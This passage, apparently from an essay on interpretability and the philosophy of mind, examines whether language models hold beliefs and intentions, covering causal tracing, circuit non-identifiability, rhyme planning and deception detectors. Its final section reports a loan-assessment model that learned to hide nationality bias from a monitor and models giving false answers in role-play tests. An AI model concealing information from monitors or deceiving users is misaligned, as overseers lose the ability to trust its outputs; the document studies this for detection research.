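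This result makes it harder to treat the state behind a model's report as its belief. Evans required one state to lie behind a believer's different judgements, but here the state that controls what the model says about the colour has no effect on what the model infers from the colour. The two outputs could still have a common cause, because each search was for directions that changed one output. A search for directions that changed both might have found a state further upstream.

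### Two ways of holding "p or q"

One objection to Chalmers's thought logging is that a list of attitudes leaves out differences in how a network arrives at them. Suppose a user asks two networks whether a meeting is on Thursday or Friday. One network stores "the meeting is on Thursday". It looks up the day and then applies a general procedure for "or". The other stores "the meeting is on Thursday or Friday" as a separate item and retrieves it. Both answer yes, and a log would record for both the belief that the meeting is on Thursday or Friday.

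If the organiser moves the meeting to Monday, the network that looks up the day will stop saying "Thursday or Friday" as soon as it updates the day, while the other network could update the day and keep saying it. The networks may also handle new pairs of propositions differently, because a general procedure for "or" should work on any pair, but retrieving one stored item doesn't help with a new one.

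Chalmers can partly answer this objection, because his ideal log would also include reasons and mechanisms. It would show that p is the reason for "p or q" in one network but not in the other. The objection therefore applies to a log that only lists propositions, not to the fuller log he hopes for.

A functionalist can also point out that this is a difference in causal role. A tester could find it by moving the meeting to Monday and asking again, without knowing anything about circuits. But there are too many combinations of propositions to try them all, and most tests of "Thursday or Friday" would not include that one. Someone who knew that the second network stores the disjunction separately would know to try it. In cases like this, knowing the mechanism helps the tester predict which parts of the role are likely to fail, though it doesn't provide a new standard for belief.

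### Locating a fact and changing it

It is natural to expect that finding where a model stores a fact will also show how to change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to do both. Their method for locating facts, causal tracing, works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 92%.
2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability falls to 0.1%.
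3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations at one token, in a few neighbouring layers. Measure how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

On average, the largest effects were in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights in one of these layers so that the model gives a false answer. ROME worked very well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the facts.

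Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

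Part of the explanation may be that almost every edit succeeded. At every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, so there was little variation in success to predict. But they also found little relationship between location and success with other editing methods, measures of success, models and ways of locating facts. When they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing results did become related to success, but ignoring them and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

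Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total, so an edit can add "Portland" before or after the place where the model retrieves "Seattle", without replacing anything. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact, and knowing where it stores the fact doesn't help much in choosing where to edit. This doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where the information is.

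Later work has raised the standard for edits. Slocum and colleagues found that models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the false facts in related tasks. Training on documents worked much better, though it involves no decision about where to store the facts. So far, precision about location seems to have helped very little in changing a model's beliefs rather than just its answers.

The belief heads, by contrast, provide some evidence that knowing which heads matter is useful, although less so in larger models. Mechanist trained a probe to recognise which kind of question a Pythia model was answering, and then strengthened the corresponding heads. On propositions that it had not used to find the heads, accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest model, 8.8 in the middle one and 3.5 in the largest. A hint in the prompt about how to answer added at most 3.1 points. Wang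 and colleagues compare the gains with those from the hint, but not with the effect of strengthening other heads. After the GPT-J results, that missing comparison matters most, because other heads might have worked just as well.

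## Is there a single mechanism to find?

If other heads would have improved the answers as much as the belief heads did, finding heads that improve the answers is not the same as finding the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers' usual criteria for a good explanation leave only one, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They use the statistical term non-identifiability for cases where several incompatible explanations meet every criterion equally well.

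### 45,543 interpretations of one network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), outputting 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. In the second, they started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for units that might play the roles of its variables.

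| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| Interpretations of each circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations altogether | 45,543 |
| Algorithms tested with swaps | 2 |
| Algorithms that passed perfectly | 2 |
| Ways of matching these two algorithms to units, all with an IIA of 100% | 159 |

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. In one of its circuits, two units in the first hidden layer respond to the inputs in the same way. Both are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. To read a unit as a logic gate, we have to choose a cut-off and count any activation above it as 1:

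| Inputs | Activation of either unit | With a low cut-off | With a high cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

Each unit computes "not both" with its low cut-off and "neither" with its high one. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the network needs one of each. In one explanation, the first unit computes "not both" (with a cut-off of −0.003) and the second computes "neither" (0.693). In another, the first computes "neither" (0.321) and the second "not both" (0.230). The later units combine the two accordingly. Both explanations give the right answer for every input and fit every unit's activations, but they differ on what each unit does. One cut-off per unit is enough to produce this conflict, without the unlimited alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

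We can distinguish these two explanations with a swap that copies only the first unit's activation from the source (0, 1) into the base (0, 0). This puts the first unit at the middle level and leaves the second high. According to the first explanation, "not both" and "neither" are then both true, so the output should be 0. According to the second, "not both" is true but "neither" is false, so the output should be 1. Both explanations met the criterion for interpretations because it only requires them to fit the network's activations on ordinary inputs.

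Testing with swaps reduces the number of explanations but doesn't leave just one. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested all of them on this second network. Four passed perfectly, each in several locations, but the four are closely related. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same statement in different words. The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. The counts therefore exaggerate how many distinct algorithms the network might be using, but there are still several places where it might carry out the algorithm.

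When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for research on belief, because a language model does many things with the same components. But these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently.

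### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence: after reading A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, the model should predict D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed condition. They searched three times per condition in each model, using new words each time, and found 75 circuits. Their search method removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the model's predictions hardly change without it.

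The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. From these results alone, someone could easily conclude that the models have a special mechanism for copying rare words.

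Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits were specialised by running each one on words from the other conditions, where a specialised circuit should do much worse. In the largest model, the circuits scored an average of 88% on the condition they came from and 86% on the others. However, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the others.

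They also ran a more targeted version of the test. They started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, added the connections specific to one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

A value near 1 means the added connections help equally with all words, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. The value ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the circuit's own condition and 73.3 points on the others.

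We can't be sure what this version tested. The paper defines the added connections as those found in only one condition, and it reports that such connections contribute almost nothing. But the gains are as large as the whole difference between the core and the full circuit. The added sets may therefore include connections that two, three or four conditions share, which we would expect to transfer. The test with whole circuits doesn't have this problem.

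In the largest model, the strict core (the connections found in all five conditions) recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The connections found in at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Attention heads already known to copy repeated sequences were concentrated in the strict core. The searches seem to have repeatedly found the same central mechanism but differed in which interchangeable connections they included.

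To check that their test would not find every pair of circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues needed a positive control, a case in which they knew there were two mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy what had followed a certain word earlier in the prompt or give that word's partner from a memorised list. In six of the networks, switching off most of the attention heads ruined the copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off the other parts of the same layers did the reverse. In these networks, circuits found by repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits of different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06).

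The control shows that the transfer test can detect a large difference between mechanisms, but it might miss a subtler one, such as two ways of copying that use the same kinds of component. The researchers also got high transfer efficiencies, between 94% and 99%, on a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject. So for these two tasks, there is good evidence that different circuits can be partial descriptions of one mechanism.

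### Two analysts, one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports much less agreement. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of the same model. Using GPT-2 Small and the indirect object identification task, the one with two names, Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to score connections, what to put in place of a removed activation, how to measure success, and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

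Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components took part. The most common statement, at 41% of the total, was that many components in early layers produced the behaviour. The next, at 28%, was that a few components in late layers produced it. Two statements chosen at random conflicted 73% of the time. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by whether they were mainly in the early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs differed.

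These circuits might still have been interchangeable in what they did, as the Pythia circuits seemed to be. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of them, but agreement can arise by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will agree on 82% of examples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

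κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.015 for these circuits, and Mahale concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable.

The quality of the circuits probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits contained only ten of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% for the worst circuit sizes to 95% for the best. A circuit that chooses correctly between two names 51% of the time is barely better than chance, so there is no reason to expect two such circuits to succeed on the same examples.

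Circuit quality can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even for the most accurate circuits. But when two circuits are both right 95% of the time, kappa depends on whether their few mistakes coincide. Circuits that share a central mechanism could fail on different examples because the analyst removed different things around it. The low kappa therefore shows that the circuits are not interchangeable on individual examples, but not that they are different mechanisms. Similarly, the 78 to 93% agreement between Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because circuits that accurate would agree about as often by chance. Their transfer results are better evidence.

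The Pythia study used one method and changed the words, whereas Mahale kept the task and changed the method. Some methods are designed to find components that can do the task alone, and others to find components that the model can't do without. These can be different components, so some of the conflicting statements are about different things. Even so, pairs of circuits chosen with the same measure of success disagreed 59% of the time. GPT-2 Small may have several distinct ways of doing this task, but Mahale's results don't distinguish that possibility from the effects of the methods. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to say where in a model a belief is.

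### What it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism

Both studies looked for many circuits in a single model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares different networks that do the same thing and calculates how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about what is inside them.

Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Each network had six hidden units and was 100% accurate. The researchers used interchange interventions on groups of units to find out which ones carried this information. They defined a network's circuit size as the number of units in the smallest group for which more than 90% of these interventions succeeded. The circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

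They ran the same kind of test on attention heads in six GPT-2 models, using the task with two names. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 Small needed three heads. The other five models, which differed from one another only in their random seed, needed two each. These sizes depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, one of the five models went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed. A small change in the success rate had moved its best pair across the threshold. A difference in circuit size may therefore reflect a slight difference between networks rather than a different algorithm.

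To see how much evidence such a claim needs, suppose a tester believes that swapping a certain pair of heads works more than 90% of the time. Consider all the networks for which this is false, and pick the one that would be hardest to distinguish from the real network with the experiments available. The quantity D* is the average amount of evidence that each experiment gives against this rival, if the tester chooses experiments as well as possible:

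D* = max over w, min over rivals, of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

Here wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a, Pₐ gives the probabilities of its results in the real network, and P′ₐ gives their probabilities in the rival. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how quickly results from the real network would reveal that they did not come from the rival. If the tester accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim, then any procedure that is sure to establish the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many experiments:

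N = log(1/α) / D*

Suppose that swapping the pair really works 95% of the time. The closest rival is a network in which it works exactly 90% of the time, so

D* = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, and the tester needs at least about 180 swaps. If swapping the pair works only 91% of the time, D* falls to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. When the success rate is near the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed to establish the claim.

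If some rival would give exactly the same results in every available experiment, D* is zero and no amount of data can establish the claim. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback and one without, whose outputs at a certain delay had exactly the same probabilities. A tester who only set the inputs and read the outputs at that delay could never tell which network it was. Recording one internal unit as well would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

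The researchers then tested the theory on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, such as the claim that at most two heads are enough to carry the answer, they recorded a prediction of how many interventions it would take. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

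These successes are compatible with non-identifiability because neither claim requires a unique set of heads or specifies what the heads compute. One example is enough to show that some set of at most two heads suffices, and the claim stays true if there are others. Showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions when the smaller sets included pairs. But a strict enough question can have a unique answer. In each of the five similar GPT-2 models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold.

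### Self-repair

Even if only one pair of heads normally carries an answer, other heads may be able to take over. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (not the McGrath of McGrath and Russin) found that when they disabled important attention heads, other heads compensated by contributing more. They called this the Hydra effect. Kevin Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names.

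Self-repair makes it harder to interpret experiments that switch components off. Suppose a tester disables the head that carries "Thursday" to the answer, and the model still answers "Thursday". That head may have been the only one supplying the answer until it was disabled. To find out, the tester could measure what the head contributes in an ordinary run, or replace its activation with one from a run where the answer is "Friday". Neither method is guaranteed to avoid the problem, since later heads might respond to a swap too.

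Self-repair may be a case of multiple realisability within one network, where one head realises part of the belief that the meeting is on Thursday before the intervention and a different head does so afterwards. This requires the belief to survive the intervention, which an unchanged answer is not enough to show. The backup head might restore the answer without restoring the schedule or the deadline for the slides, and then only part of the belief's role would have a second realiser. And if the backup head copies the day in the same way as the first, Shapiro would not count it as a different realiser.

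Finding many circuits is even weaker evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons for the variety they found: the search may be noisy, several small circuits may each be good enough to pass the test, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. Only the third would mean that one network contains several realisers. To test for it, researchers would have to disable several of the circuits and see whether the others take over.

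### Different explanations, one algorithm

One reply to all this is that many of the competing explanations are really the same. The XOR formulas "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are an obvious case, but in others it takes research to find out. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks could learn two procedures for it, which they called the clock and the pizza. Both represent numbers as points on a circle. In simplified form, with the numbers on a clock face:

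- **Clock.** Add the two angles. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock at 150°, which makes 420°. This is the same as 60°, or two o'clock.
- **Pizza.** Find the point midway between the two numbers. It lies in the direction of seven o'clock, at 210°. Double this angle to get 420°, or two o'clock again.

The procedures differ when the two numbers are opposite each other, as 9 and 3 are. Their midpoint is then the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The pizza procedure therefore needs other circles, on which the same numbers are not opposite. But in 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that such networks share one abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, different groups of units each narrow down the possible answers, and the network combines their results. Similarly, a number's remainders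 after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify it among the whole numbers from 0 to 14.

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then repeatedly test whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, ignoring differences that a linear transformation could remove. The score is 1 if the network's own variant is closer only half the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if its own variant is always closer.

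Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and the other two counted. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting network paired with a counting one scored only 0.01. On the task with two names, the average score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, but it is not an entirely independent check, because the researchers used those published circuits to decide which parts of the models they could safely change.

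The difficulty with this reply is deciding how abstract the description should be. Every explanation of the XOR network includes the fact that it computes XOR, so there is only one explanation at that level, but it leaves out how the network works. For a belief attribution, the belief's causal role is a rough guide to the right level. If two explanations predict the same effects of every relevant change to the evidence, the goals and the model's other beliefs, the difference between them doesn't matter to whether the model has the belief. If the pizza procedure makes a network less reliable for some pairs of numbers, that difference could affect what the network can do with what it represents.

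Another reply is that we don't need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as researchers say so openly. They compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison works only if the explanations agree about everything we might want to predict. The two explanations of the XOR circuit agreed on every ordinary input but not on the result of a swap, so someone who relied on the wrong one would sometimes fail to control the network. Researchers can use disagreements like this to choose their next experiment.

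### Which belief attributions are affected

Claims about where a belief is located are weakened most. If a tester finds a set of heads that is enough to carry "Thursday" to the schedule, it doesn't follow that the belief is located in those heads. It also becomes harder to show that two beliefs are stored separately, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought everyday psychology requires. In the largest Pythia model, two searches for the same copying circuit found circuits that overlapped by less than 40%. So even if the circuits for "the meeting is on Thursday" and "the office is closed on Monday" have little in common, that is weak evidence of separate storage unless repeated searches for the same belief agree much better.

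The possibility of multiple mechanisms also weakens arguments that a model lacks a belief. Suppose a sceptic finds a circuit that produces "Thursday" by repeating the last weekday in the message, and this circuit accounts for all the answers in a test. The model might also contain a circuit that represents the day of the meeting and accounts for those answers equally well. The sceptic has to rule out every possible circuit of this second kind, which is much harder than showing that one exists.

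For representationalists, the most serious uncertainty is about content. Several beliefs can fit the same behaviour. The XOR unit could be computing "not both" or "neither", which suggests that a state inside a language model could be ambiguous in the same way. A researcher who found such a state would need an intervention that separates the two readings to know which belief to attribute.

The claim that some state in the model plays the role of a belief about the meeting is much safer, because a functionalist needs only one such state and finding a second doesn't refute the claim. Evans's requirement of a common cause also allows backups, provided that each one supplies the answer, the schedule and the deadline. The requirement isn't met if one pathway supplies the answer and an unrelated one supplies the schedule. A tester could check this by changing "Thursday" to "Friday" in each pathway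 separately and then in both together. If all three outputs shift only when both pathways change, the pathways are probably duplicates. If each change shifts a different output, the model holds the day in two places, and its outputs might come to conflict about when the meeting is.

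## Do the same tests work for intentions and lies?

Suppose the user now asks the assistant to book a room for the Thursday meeting, and it chooses the large room at ten o'clock. An observer might say that the assistant intends to book that room. To test this, we need a description of what intentions do, as we needed one for beliefs. The best-known description comes from a 1987 book by Bratman, the philosopher who distinguished acceptance from belief. Applied to the booking, it has four parts:

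- The intention directs action. The assistant sends the request, and if the booking system rejects it, the assistant notices and tries again.
- It closes deliberation. The assistant stops comparing rooms and turns to narrower questions, such as whom to invite.
- It persists. The assistant reconsiders the room only if it learns something important, such as that twenty more people are coming.
- It constrains other plans. If the user asks for a phone call at ten on Thursday, the assistant points out the clash. Bratman calls this a "screen of admissibility" for other intentions.

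*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which summarises this account, adds that someone who intends an outcome must believe it is possible. Desires play a smaller role. The user can want both a meeting on Thursday and a Thursday without meetings, but can't sensibly intend both. A tester can check much of this without looking inside the model, by making the room unavailable, asking for a call that clashes, or mentioning a slightly nicer room.

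An intention also differs from a prediction of what one will do. The philosopher Iwan Williams gives an example in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. If I believe there is beer in the fridge and the fridge is empty, I should change my belief, but if I intend to put beer in the fridge, I should change what is in the fridge. The two are easy to confuse in a language model because it was first trained to predict how other people's texts continue. A state that represents a word several places ahead could be a prediction of the text or a plan for it.

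One way to tell whether a state is an intention or a forecast is to replace the word the model was about to write with one that makes the expected ending awkward but still possible. A forecast should change to fit the new text. If the state is an intention, the model should tend to reach the same ending another way.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on planning inside a language model. It studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there. Both methods produce couplets,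 so the finished poem doesn't show which one the model used.

The researchers built a simplified replacement for parts of the network, made of features that are easier to interpret than the network's ordinary units. Some of these are output features, which make the model more likely to write a particular word. Output features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

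*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the line ended with "a powerful habit" when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, and with "green" when they put "green" in place of "rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, suppressing a feature for words that rhyme with "it" made the line end with "jaguar".

The change from "starving" to "powerful" is at least as informative as the change of rhyme. "Starving" suits a rabbit but not a habit, so the state at the end of the first line seems to have influenced the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* includes this influence in its definition of planning, under which a model plans a word if it represents the word at an earlier position and this representation influences all the tokens leading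 up to the word.

A single couplet doesn't tell us how common such planning is, and studies of other models disagree about the details. *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planned rhymes even in the smallest models it tested, though they were weaker there. Intervening at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model, but intervening at the line break did so only in some. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced couplet circuits and found much less planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line, which is closer to improvisation. The two results are compatible if an early state slightly favours some rhymes and a later process largely determines the choice, but other models may not plan couplets as Claude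 3.5 Haiku did.

Probes can also make planning look more common than it is, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines two kinds of position in the text. The first is where a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations much better than elsewhere. The second is where replacing the activations with those from a run with a different rhyme pushes the output towards that rhyme. A position can be the first kind without being the second, just as a probe can find a truth direction that the model never uses.

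### Tasks as intentions

Function vectors are another candidate for an intention. Given the prompt "rich, poor; young, old; big, small; up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues identified the attention heads that contribute most to tasks of this kind, averaged each head's output over many examples, and added the averages to get a function vector for the task. When they inserted the vector for opposites while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples in the prompt, it produced "rare". Other vectors made models translate into Spanish or name a country's capital. Williams and Tim Bayne suggest in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that these states may play some of an intention's role in guiding action, because they represent something to be done.

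Williams later compared function vectors and output features with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, drawing heavily on Bratman. His assessment, which he explained to the AITEC Philosophy Podcast and which Friedman and Duede also describe, is roughly as follows:

| Property | Function vectors | Output features in the couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Directing action | Inserting one starts the task | Suppressing one changes the line |
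| Reaching ahead in time | Some evidence, over at least ten tokens | Some evidence, over at least ten tokens |
| Abstraction | "Opposite" applies to any suitable word | "Rhymes with 'it'" leaves the word open |
| Planning | The original research did not examine it | A rhyme feature activates possible end words, which shape the line |
| Commitment | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The first row needs a qualification. A model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, and an output feature that is active during the reading isn't directing any writing yet. Williams thinks it may only be describing the text at that point. He also separates what a state does from what it is for. A heart pumps blood, and it is for pumping blood because doing so helped animals' ancestors survive. If a model has learned only to predict other people's text, training may never have favoured a "rabbit" feature for making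 the model write "rabbit". Training on the model's own answers could have done so. Hofweber and colleagues made a similar argument about belief, and it has the same consequence here. If a state's function depends on why training favoured it, no experiment on the finished network could settle whether the state directs action.

Williams most doubts that the model commits to an outcome, as intention requires. Someone can want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but intending to go on holiday means choosing one. In the model, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both seem to influence the line. The program picks the last word at random from the network's probabilities, so another run might end differently. Williams therefore describes these states as biasing the model towards an outcome without committing it to one. He suspects that this may be true of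 current architectures in general, which activate many features at once.

Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives in mind. They cite recent philosophy of action on "Plan B" reasoning, in which a person carries out one plan in a way that leaves a good fallback open. For example, a traveller who intends to catch the nine o'clock train might buy a flexible ticket so that she can take the ten o'clock if she misses it. The possibility of taking the later train has influenced what she does, although she is fully committed to the earlier one.

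So the influence of "habit" doesn't rule out an intention to write "rabbit". The change to "a powerful habit" looks like a fallback, since the model adapted the line to its second choice. But the traveller will take the later train only if something goes wrong with her first plan. If the model sometimes ends with "habit" when nothing has made "rabbit" harder to reach, it has not settled on "rabbit" in the way she has settled on the nine o'clock. A tester could stop the model at each word of the line, let it finish many times from there, and record the endings. If the model had committed to an ending, nearly all the completions from early in the line onward would share it, and the exceptions would mostly follow a randomly chosen word that made that ending harder to reach.

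For longer tasks, part of the commitment may lie outside the network's activations. An assistant booking a room often writes down its plan and rereads it later. If a tester changes "book the large room" in its notes to "book the small room" and the assistant carries on with the small one, the written sentence was helping to maintain the plan. Bratman's description doesn't require an intention to be in any particular place, so a functionalist can accept the note as part of what realises the intention. A tester who examined only the activations at one token would miss the note.

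### What makes a false statement a lie

Suppose the assistant tells Priya the meeting is on Tuesday. On the usual account, this is a lie only if the assistant believes the meeting is not on Tuesday, asserts that it is, and aims to mislead her. If it missed the announcement, it is mistaken. If Priya asked it to play a forgetful office assistant, neither of them takes the statement as information. Assertion itself may depend on intention, since on one traditional view, to assert something is to intend the hearer to believe it. Williams and Bayne propose, in the abstract on PhilPeople, that chatbots are "proto-assertors", whose statements fall short of full assertion.

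Developers want a detector that warns them when a model is deceiving them, especially when its behaviour shows no sign of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet tell whether such a detector works. To evaluate one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Researchers can apply that label only if they know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

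Their working definition of belief follows Dennett's, on which it is right to attribute a belief to a system insofar as doing so helps predict what the system will do. In practice, they use the connections between beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. An animal's desires are usually fairly obvious (food, safety and so on), so we can infer its beliefs from what it does. We are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs change more easily with context.

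We can catch a human liar when her actions contradict what she says. A chatbot does little except talk, so if it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in the next, there may be no action to show which statement reflects its belief.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Many deceptive behaviours don't require an intention to mislead. Smith and colleagues distinguish camouflage, like a stick insect's, from responses to a cue, like an opossum playing dead, and from bluffs, like a poker player's, which depend on what the player thinks her opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be responding to a cue or bluffing. If it goes on whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

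The same question arises about a model trained in an earlier study to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application and another made the decision. The model was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been deliberately concealing information, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants without representing the monitor. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but say they would need to investigate further to tell.

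Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one scenario from a benchmark called MASK, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and after an incident the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini models whether they would expect to see such a prompt in real use, larger and newer models generally found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI researcher. Smith and colleagues accept that the question itself may have made the model consider something it had not considered while answering the President.

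In another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted the user to believe the answer would be unlikely to add that. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was combining a refusal with the instruction to reply with a letter, although a model that was trying to deceive the user, but was bad at it, might also give itself away.

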